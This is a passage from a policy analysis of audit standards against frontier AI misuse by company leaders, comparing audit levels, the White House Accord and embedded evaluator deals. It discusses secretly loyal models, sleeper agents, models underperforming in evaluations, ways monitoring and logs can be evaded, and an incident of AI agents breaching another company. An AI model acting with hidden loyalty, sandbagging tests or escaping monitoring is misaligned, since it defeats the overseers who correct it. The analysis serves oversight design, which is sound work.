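# Requirements for an audit standard against misuse of frontier AI by company leaders

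## Misuse by company leaders and how an audit works

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. These companies use their newest models themselves, which researchers call internal deployment. They sometimes do so for months before the public can, and they may never release some models. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified outside party, who judges it against set criteria and states a conclusion. Auditors examine the accounts of large companies every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for frontier AI developers, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards.

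Under professional auditing standards, a financial auditor assumes neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. But the auditor depends on managers for documents, system access and explanations. At a frontier AI developer, the same few people may control the models, the staff who run them and the records of who used them. An audit standard against misuse by company leaders would have to work even if the chief executive were the person misusing the models.

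### Who counts as leadership, and what counts as misuse

Leadership here means the people who can order others to set aside a control or can change who checks it: the chief executive, a controlling founder, senior executives, and directors acting with them. Leadership misuse occurs when these leaders, or people acting on their orders, use the company's AI systems for unauthorised purposes such as gaining illegitimate power or hiding wrongdoing.

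A chief executive can authorise almost anything inside the company, so the definition only works if "unauthorised" is judged against something the leader cannot change alone, such as the law, the company's charter, a decision of the full board or a public commitment. A poor business decision that a leader takes openly is not leadership misuse. Neither is the theft of model files by an engineer acting alone, although it may do as much harm.

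In a hypothetical case, a chief executive phones the company's infrastructure lead and asks for a session on an unreleased model. Engineers have removed the model's refusals, so it complies with requests that the public version would turn down. The chief executive wants the session open by evening, wants no record of it, and mentions a confidential legal matter. The infrastructure lead has the permissions to do all this alone.

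The permissions are privileged access because they let a person change systems, remove safeguards or use unreleased models in ways ordinary staff cannot. The instruction is a bypass order because it tells someone to skip, disable or avoid recording a control. The missing entry would have been an access record, showing who used which model, when, with what permissions and on whose approval. The chief executive may want the model for a harmless purpose, but without a record an auditor would have no way to find out.

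### Routes to misuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the most likely to try. They describe exclusive access to powerful systems, models secretly loyal to one person, and the replacement of staff who might refuse an order.

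Exclusive access is the route closest to the invented case. In April 2025, when the three authors wrote, employees at AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, and the public received more restricted versions some months later. The authors expect companies to narrow employees' access as models become more dangerous. These limits may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use and cite respectable reasons such as productivity or lower legal liability. A sensible precaution against misuse by ordinary staff can therefore leave very few people with access to the strongest models. Senior figures also influence how a company divides its computing power and could direct more of it to their own projects.

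A secretly loyal model appears to serve its users or its institution while it advances the interests of one person. Researchers have built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide a trained goal until they can act on it. Davidson and his co-authors concede that the deception shown by 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that the technical work would have been very hard to hide inside a company. They expect this obstacle to shrink once AI systems do most of the research. A chief executive could then have those systems insert the loyalty, and each generation of models could pass it to the next.

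Secret loyalty in a model would also undermine the tests an auditor might rely on. The person or group it is loyal to could tell it to underperform in an evaluation to hide what it can do. Auditors might also fail to detect the loyalty because their AI tools are weaker than the company's, or because they have too little access to the model's internals and training data.

Replacing staff with AI removes a check that organisations rarely write down. An order to bypass controls normally goes to a person who can refuse, delay or report it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical constraints, but management argues that these would harm productivity and gets its way. The resulting system would comply with an instruction to put a secret loyalty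 into the next model if the instruction broke no law. Leaders could make this decision without planning to seize power, since they have everyday reasons to prefer obedient systems.

The routes also reinforce one another. Exclusive access to strong research models makes it easier to insert a secret loyalty unnoticed, and an obedient AI workforce can insert it without human witnesses.

One objection is that a leader who wanted power would remove any safeguards in the way. Forethought accepts that this could happen with many safeguards, but answers that some depend on the consent of other powerful parties, and that many leaders would act only if an easy opportunity came up. The second answer is more useful for auditing, because a requirement that makes an unrecorded session awkward to arrange might deter a leader who would never have planned one, even if a determined leader could get round it.

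### Power gathered out of sight

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) look more closely at what happens inside the company. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They distinguish internal access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a few individuals such as the leadership. In the narrowest case, only the chief executive can use the system. Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight if the few people with access are also bound to strict secrecy.

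Access can include control over the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. Someone who can rewrite these instructions could tell the model to always favour their own interests. Stix and colleagues cite a report of a somewhat related case at the AI company xAI. The system prompt of its Grok 3 model reportedly once included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this. Stix and colleagues do not claim that a leader ordered the change.

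In the main hypothetical scenario, an executive and a small number of trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next model. They begin to use it for personal objectives, either by design or by drifting slowly from harmless uses. Older forms of corporate abuse usually need intermediaries and leave a paper trail. Here the model could do much of the work, from drafting persuasive material to planning complex schemes, so fewer people would know.

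Outsiders might not notice rapid progress either if it came from better software, because it would not require the new data centres or large chip purchases that have until now been outward signs of a company's advance. The paper gives a rough calculation, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given level of performance requires, improves threefold each year and that AI research assistants raise this to ninefold. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company would make what used to be a year's progress in six months. A yearly audit would then find that the company had made two years' progress at the old pace since the last audit.

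Both works are threat analyses, and neither records a case in which an AI company's leaders did these things. Davidson and his co-authors say that all of their routes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that singular and secret loyalties also depend on wide deployment in institutions such as governments and armed forces. Stix and her co-authors acknowledge that parts of their account are speculative because very little public information exists about internal deployment.

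The invented case requires much less than either analysis assumes. To hide wrongdoing or prepare an attack on a critic, a leader might need only a capable model that doesn't refuse requests and an evening of unlogged use, and would not need superhuman AI or a robot army. This is an inference from the definition of leadership misuse, not evidence of how often such misuse happens.

### What an audit is

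Financial auditing supplies most of the vocabulary, so the basic terms are easiest to explain from there.

In a listed company, a board committee usually hires the auditor, and the company pays. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer can also demand an audit as a condition of something the company wants. The parties then agree on the scope, meaning the activities, systems and period the auditor will examine.

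The auditor also needs specific criteria, because no one can verify a claim as general as "the company is well run". Financial auditors check accounts against accounting standards. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use the company's own safety and security policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. The choice of criteria matters because, if a company's policy allows the chief executive to waive a logging rule, an unrecorded session may comply with that policy.

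The auditor then gathers evidence by reading records, watching procedures, repeating calculations, interviewing staff and asking third parties such as banks to confirm what the company has reported. Auditors check samples because they cannot inspect everything.

Near the end of an audit, senior managers sign a letter of written representations confirming that they have met their responsibilities, given the auditor all relevant information and disclosed any fraud they know of. The letter makes clear who is responsible and can prompt a manager to mention something awkward. The auditor still needs other evidence, because a dishonest manager can sign the letter too.

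Auditors state how confident they are in their conclusions. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and lets the auditor make a positive statement, for example that the accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance rests on less work, mostly enquiries and comparisons, and the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose their own scale of AI Assurance Levels, on which auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

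Deception should be treated separately from error because it defeats methods that work well against error. Suppose that 5 percent of the entries in an access log, scattered at random, lack a required approval because of carelessness. An auditor who draws 60 entries has a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one of them. Now suppose that every entry is in order, but the infrastructure lead has kept one session out of the log. The auditor has no chance of finding that session in the log, whether they read 60 entries or all of them.

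Auditors test a record's accuracy and completeness separately. They test accuracy by picking an entry and looking for the event behind it. To test completeness, they have to start from some other trace of events and look for the matching entry. A person who wants to hide an event will try to control both the record and the other trace.

### How an accurate audit can miss misuse by management

Suppose the company in the invented case commissions an audit of its access controls six months after the telephone call. The account below is inferred from ordinary audit practice, not from a real engagement.

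Suppose management drafts the audit's terms to cover only the released models and the main internal platform. Citing confidentiality, it leaves out a separate research cluster that runs copies of models that don't refuse requests. If the auditor had agreed to reach a conclusion about all internal use, this exclusion would be a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps an auditor from evidence needed for a conclusion, and the auditor would have to report it. Because the two sides agreed on a narrower subject at the start, the auditor receives all the evidence needed and has no limitation to report.

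The auditor then requests the access log for the main platform, and the infrastructure team exports it. All sixty entries show a user, a time and a valid approval. Management's contact person arranges interviews with engineers who work on that platform. The interview list does not include the infrastructure lead, who knows about the evening session. The engineers answer truthfully, but none of them has heard of it.

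The chief executive signs the representation letter, which truthfully states that the auditor has received all relevant records for the systems in scope. The auditor correctly concludes that access controls on those systems worked throughout the period. An investor or official who reads the conclusion may take it to mean that nobody at the company used a powerful model without leaving a record.

The audit failed because management chose its scope and supplied the evidence. The auditor made no mistake, and a larger sample or a more careful reading would not have changed the result. If management had included the research cluster in the scope, it would have had to lie in the letter and keep the session out of the cluster's log, but the auditor would still have received that log from the people who had altered it.

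A capable auditor could ask why the most dangerous models were out of scope, or compare the log with computing bills and network traffic. In an honest company, these checks would catch a good deal of carelessness. Against misuse by leaders, the comparison helps only to the extent that they can't alter the bills and traffic data. Asking for a wider scope helps only if the auditor can take the request to someone other than the managers who refused it.

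### Management override in financial reporting

Accountants call the underlying problem management override, which means that managers set aside a working control they are responsible for. It differs from a missing or faulty control, which better design can fix. For example, a rule that two people must approve each payment may work for years, until the finance chief tells the second person to approve one without looking. Financial auditors have developed specific tests for override, because a finding that controls work for everyone else is little evidence that they work for the people at the top.

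The best-known figures on senior executives and accounting fraud come from *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study for COSO, a private-sector body that issues guidance on internal control. The study identified 347 companies with alleged accounting fraud from enforcement releases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive for some level of involvement in 72 percent of cases, the chief financial officer in 65 percent, and at least one of the two in 89 percent. Together, these percentages imply that it named both in roughly 48 percent. In an earlier study covering 1987 to 1997, it named at least one of the two in 83 percent.

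Auditors had given virtually all of the companies in these cases an unqualified (clean) opinion on their last set of misstated accounts. The largest audit firms had examined 79 percent of the companies, so obscure or unskilled auditors cannot account for the result. The median fraud lasted 24 months. A few companies already came under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which introduced audits of internal controls over financial reporting. Their auditors found the controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. These audits of internal controls are the nearest parallel to an access-control audit at an AI developer, but the sample was too small for Beasley and colleagues to draw significant conclusions.

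The study also covers only frauds that came to light and the SEC chose to pursue, so it doesn't show how often auditors catch or deter fraud. The cases are allegations, and most of the accused neither admitted nor denied guilt. Most of the frauds predate the 2002 reforms. Most importantly, "some level of involvement" is not the same as override, because a chief executive can take part in a fraud where there was no control to override.

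*Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) provides newer figures that cover theft and corruption as well as false accounts. It draws on 2,402 cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Position of the perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
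| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Owners and executives commit a minority of the frauds in the survey, but their frauds cost more than nine times as much as those of employees and last almost three times as long. Their share of cases has risen from 12 percent in the survey's first edition in 1996. The category includes both owners and hired executives, and about a fifth of the organisations surveyed had fewer than 100 staff, so the typical case may involve an organisation quite unlike a frontier AI developer.

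In the same survey, investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 to 20 percent of cases, whether the perpetrator was an employee, a manager, or an owner or executive. ACFE's data therefore do not show that executives override controls more often than other people, though they do show that frauds by owners and executives last longer and cost more. For owners and executives, investigators also cited "poor tone at the top" in 20 percent of cases, which was not among the top three weaknesses for the other groups.

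### How far the accounting evidence carries over to AI

Neither the 89 percent nor the 16 percent figure can be assumed to hold for AI misuse. Chief executives and finance chiefs are responsible for a company's accounts, so a study confined to false accounts will naturally find them there. In a survey of all workplace fraud, most perpetrators are lower down. Nobody can say what mix of senior and junior perpetrators to expect in AI misuse, because no comparable collection of cases exists. The median loss of $475,000 also cannot be used to estimate the harm from a leader who uses a model to gain illegitimate power.

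The pattern of authority carries over better, because in both settings a few people can instruct the staff who operate the controls, and those staff depend on them for their jobs. Virtually all of the 347 allegedly fraudulent companies received clean audit opinions, which is good evidence that outside auditors can miss what a company's leaders are doing, even with accounting standards, professional training and legal penalties in place. AI auditing has a shorter history, so it would be odd to expect better results from it without stronger requirements.

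AI misuse is in some ways harder to audit than financial fraud. False accounts eventually contradict facts outside the company, such as the cash a bank holds or the goods a customer received, and an auditor can write to the bank to check. But a session on an internal model may leave traces only on the company's own machines. Larger frauds also tend to need helpers, and every helper is a possible witness. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator and $324,000 where three or more people worked together. If AI systems can take over the helpers' work, as both threat analyses suppose, a large scheme might have as few witnesses as a small one.

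The auditor has one advantage here, because computers can record their own use automatically and in great detail, while a conversation between a finance chief and a bookkeeper leaves no automatic record. In the invented case, the system would normally have created an access record of the session without any effort from the infrastructure lead, so keeping the session out of the records required an order and a person willing to carry it out.

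## What current audit proposals and rules cover

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier AI developers by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, range from a few weeks of tests on one system to permanent verification of a whole company. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. An audit at either level could miss deliberate deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 add methods against such deception, but they judged in January 2026 that neither level was yet feasible.

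| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | Readiness, as stated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, after work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
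| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls its costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment starting soon after publication.

### What an auditor can see at each level

At AAL-1, the auditor tests a system from outside, much as a customer would, but can also query several versions of the model, read its written-out reasoning and switch its safety filters on or off. The company supplies an organisation chart, a list of key staff and written statements about how it trained the model, and the auditor interviews some of those staff about who reports to whom. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or a glaring gap between a policy and the company's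 own documents, but not a gap between the documents and what people actually do, an undisclosed system, or anything the company has hidden on purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a sabotage risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. They see part of the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes governance decisions. They interview staff in the safety, security, policy and product teams to compare written policy with practice. They also repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and check that the model they are examining is the one in public use. Such an audit can expose negligence, selective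 reporting of good results and policies that staff ignore. But the auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. They cannot detect long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud or systems that the company has not disclosed.

In the invented case, an AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find the unrecorded session than the auditor who read 60 log entries, because the AAL-2 auditor could ask for computing records and talk to people outside the platform team. They would still depend on the company to tell them about the separate research cluster.

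At AAL-3, every company activity is in scope by default. The lead auditor stays for several years, brings in subcontractors and has full access to the models. Auditors may examine any system, process or decision, interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety and security. Automated monitoring tracks the company's use of computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up. Auditors also review major decisions as the company makes them, and Brundage and colleagues count exceptions to safety rules among these.

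This review of exceptions is the scale's closest thing to a check on bypass orders, but it works only when someone records the exception. The chief executive in the invented case gave the order by telephone and asked for no record. The access log would not help either, because AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works as intended. The paper acknowledges that they could miss a deception in which someone has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude. It is referring to extremely sophisticated schemes, but two people could exploit the same weakness with little effort if one of them runs the log.

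At AAL-4, auditors no longer take the monitoring on trust. The company keeps logs that reveal any later changes, and auditors check the hardware itself, even destroying samples to look for signs of tampering. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections and interview staff at short notice. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for disclosing computing power that the company has not accounted for. The proposal compares this level of confidence to that of arms control treaty verification. AAL-4 auditors are expected to detect even fairly small hidden uses of a model, as well as hidden systems with their safeguards removed. The evening session fits both descriptions, and AAL-4 is the only level that clearly covers it. Even at this level, auditors could miss a completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic method.

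The scale addresses possible deception by the company. Leaders who misuse a model may be deceiving the company as well, in which case most of the staff, and perhaps most of the board, would have no reason to help them hide it. An audit aimed at leaders could also focus on the few people with privileged access and the systems they can reach. It might therefore use some AAL-4 methods, such as tamper-evident logs and interviews at short notice, without verifying every chip the company owns. This is an inference from the scale, and nobody has yet shown that such a partial audit would work.

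### Whether leaders are among the risks

An auditor with excellent access may still not look for misuse by the people in charge, so the list of risks matters as much as the level. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover at least four categories:

- intentional misuse, meaning that malicious actors use AI for harm such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud or disinformation
- unintended behaviour by AI systems, including large accidents and loss of control
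- information security, including the theft of models or data and the sabotage of AI systems
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI

None of the four categories mentions the developer's own leaders. The definition of intentional misuse does not exclude them, since a chief executive who used a model for fraud would be a malicious actor. But its examples are crimes that an outside customer could commit, so an auditor who worked from them would test whether the public version of a model refuses harmful requests. Although the information security category includes internal threats, its examples involve people who steal or tamper with something, and a chief executive rarely needs to steal because they can order staff to hand things over.

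The paper compared its list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. The list covered every incident that involved both frontier AI and very significant harm. This is reasonable evidence that the list fits harms that people notice and report, but it is little evidence about misuse by leaders, who would have both the motive and the means to keep such misuse out of any catalogue.

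A fifth category for misuse by the company's leaders, or a sentence that extends intentional misuse to them, would easily repair the omission and fit the existing framework. The paper says that the scope of audits is expected to change as threats change, and that a reader could accept the rest of the proposal while preferring a different scope.

### AEF-1 and the industry's guidance

Developers and outside evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a recently founded body, recommends baseline terms for these contracts. Brundage and colleagues call its AEF-1 the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 contains rules on independence and payment, including a duty to disclose financial dependence on the developer.

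AEF-1 also supports evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods, including what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour they are testing for, and what counts as success or failure. This would prevent management from limiting them to confirming tests that the company has selected. It would not have changed the outcome of the invented audit, because that auditor was free to choose any method for the main platform and the session took place on a different cluster.

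The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a more cautious position. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes member companies' practices for using outside assessors "where appropriate". Internal teams usually assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside assessments can complement either stage, for example by confirming a result or adding expertise. Because they start from an evaluation the company has run itself, they can catch mistakes in the company's work but are less suited to finding activities it never evaluated.

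### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
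2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both the internal team and the external auditor.

The board committee is the part most useful against leadership misuse, because it gives the auditor someone to report to other than the executives. But the Accord sets no rules for who may serve as the auditor, and the dangers it lists are things models might do: cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways. The controls are supposed to ensure that the technology behaves as intended, which it did in the invented case, because the model obeyed the person using it.

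On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and set dates for some of these steps. The Singapore-based news outlet CNA, citing the White House statement, reported that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls over model alignment by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls in place. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the one to hire an auditor.

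Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets. Unless the board acts earlier, the committee may receive reports from an auditor that management chose, under terms that management agreed to.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

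METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined areas but cannot veto publication, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the removed material. These terms followed a dispute in which both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

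Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators and chooses who joins each one. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is the only evaluator on the highest tier.

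Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the inspectors' daily presence but not their appointment, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its regulator.

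METR's arrangement would give an evaluator the best chance, among those now in operation, of hearing about the invented session. METR's staff work on site, they can look into company practices as well as models, and employees may talk to them. An infrastructure engineer who had noticed an odd gap in a log could mention it to them informally.

The arrangement does not give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding privileged material is a normal protection for a company's dealings with its lawyers, but the chief executive in the invented case justified the session by mentioning a confidential legal matter. A leader could try to claim privilege for the records of such a session, and METR could object but could not examine the records to check the claim. The arrangement also falls short of AAL-3, which gives an auditor full access to every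 model and the authority to examine any system. The reported terms do not mention any test of whether staff would refuse an order from a senior executive.

### OpenAI's pilots and its November agreements

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they saw internal code and documentation and met some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, so if the report had concerned a senior executive, nobody outside the company would have been given the full version.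 OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

That summer, outside researchers also investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers had six days on site over three visits, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) questions how complete the investigation was, citing this admission. The admission also indicates a practical limit on any audit of access records, because broad access is of little use to a team that cannot read what it receives.

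In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements supported the Accord's commitment to independent assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

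Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet agreed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and both sides intend to do a longer follow-up in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's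 own researchers.

All four assessments are about the models. Apollo's work could reveal a secret loyalty, because a model that secretly served one person would be deceiving most of its developers. It would be unlikely to reveal an executive who misused an obedient model, since the model would not be subverting anyone's instructions. thezvi criticises a related gap, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who did check this would have a reason to ask who can switch off logging.

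OpenAI also has considerable influence over what the assessors see. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the outside teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI contests, but other accounts support the broader point about access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It selects the employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can suggest others.

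The rules on staff contact matter most for leadership misuse. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports both positions.

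Suppose the infrastructure lead in the invented case worked under these rules and wanted to tell Apollo about the telephone call. If the lead were not on the approved list, the company would learn of the contact before Apollo heard the details. The subject of the call would also fall outside Apollo's four claims. Apollo could publish what it learned from the conversation only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

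Employees may also hesitate because of earlier dismissals. Before the agreements, OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, including the technical contact for the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to discourage others from talking to assessors.

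Under the November agreements, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms improve on the summer pilot, in which the evaluators could not disclose the redactions at all.

### The EU Code and two American state laws

Companies can end voluntary arrangements whenever they want, so legal texts matter too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for oversight and assurance within the company, protect whistleblowers and keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Their reports must document external evaluations alongside their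 own risk analysis. Under the Code, external evaluators should also have appropriate access, but the Code describes this access only in general terms.

The record-keeping duty is useful because an auditor could ask for entries from years earlier. But the company keeps the records, so a leader could still alter an entry or prevent staff from creating one. The records also concern safety and risk management, so they need not include a log of every session that an executive requests.

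Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with the Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Code fully covers intentional misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers emergent social phenomena. The two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover intentional misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover emergent social phenomena.

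An auditor who uses applicable law as the standard therefore has a broader list of risks to check under the EU Code than under either state law.

### The main instruments compared

The table compares the main instruments on six questions. A dash means the published accounts cited above mention no rule on the point, although an unpublished contract may contain one.

| Instrument | Who appoints the assessor? | Who sets the scope? | Does anyone test bypass orders? | Who holds the records? | Can staff reach the assessor? | Who gets the findings? |
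|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 (Brundage and colleagues) | Left open, with a warning against choice by the company | A contract, which the auditor should be able to adjust | No | The company | Through interviews: key staff at AAL-1, several departments at AAL-2 | Board, executives and sometimes regulators; a summary for the public |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 (Brundage and colleagues) | Independent selection of several teams at AAL-4 | The auditor may examine anything | Not directly; auditors review safety exceptions and, at AAL-4, attack the verification tools | The company, with tamper-evident logs at AAL-4 | Yes; all relevant staff, with whistleblower bounties at AAL-4 | As above, plus an oversight body that receives unredacted reports |
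| White House Accord (National Law Review) | The company | Broad subject set by the Accord; details left open | – | – | – | An independent board committee |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR (NDTV) | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with three kinds of information off limits | – | Anthropic | Yes; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Anthropic and the public, with narrow redactions |
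| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo (UA.News) | OpenAI | Agreement between OpenAI and Apollo | – | OpenAI | Approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | OpenAI and the public, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu) | – | – | – | The company, for at least ten years | Whistleblower protection, but no stated route to an assessor | Readers of the company's report, which documents external evaluations |

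## Who appoints, pays and removes the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside the two companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord will also hire their own auditors, because the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

Someone has to choose the auditor, set the fee, and decide whether to renew the contract or end it early. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on an audit's result, but they say this is not enough, because an auditor might still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. In an audit for misuse by company leaders, the chief executive could be both the client and the subject of the findings.

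The table compares four designs. Companies already use the first two, and Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funding pools and industry levies among possible alternatives. The last column is inferred from how each design works.

| Who appoints | Selection | Fee | Renewal and dismissal | Where a leader could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Executives pick a firm | Executives negotiate it | Executives decide | At every step |
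| Independent board committee | The committee picks, often from firms that management suggests | The committee sets it and the company pays | The committee decides | The choice of committee members, and the information they receive |
| Regulator | Officials assign a firm from an approved list | The regulator sets it | The regulator decides | Politicians who fund the regulator or appoint its head |
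| Levy-funded pool | An administrator assigns a firm, possibly by lot | A fixed tariff, paid from the pool | The term ends on a set date; the administrator can dismiss for cause | Seats on the body that runs the pool, and the size of the levy |

Under all four designs, a leader can still influence the lead auditor by offering them a well-paid job, or delay every request until the auditor gives up. These tactics need separate rules.

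### The audit committee rule in US law

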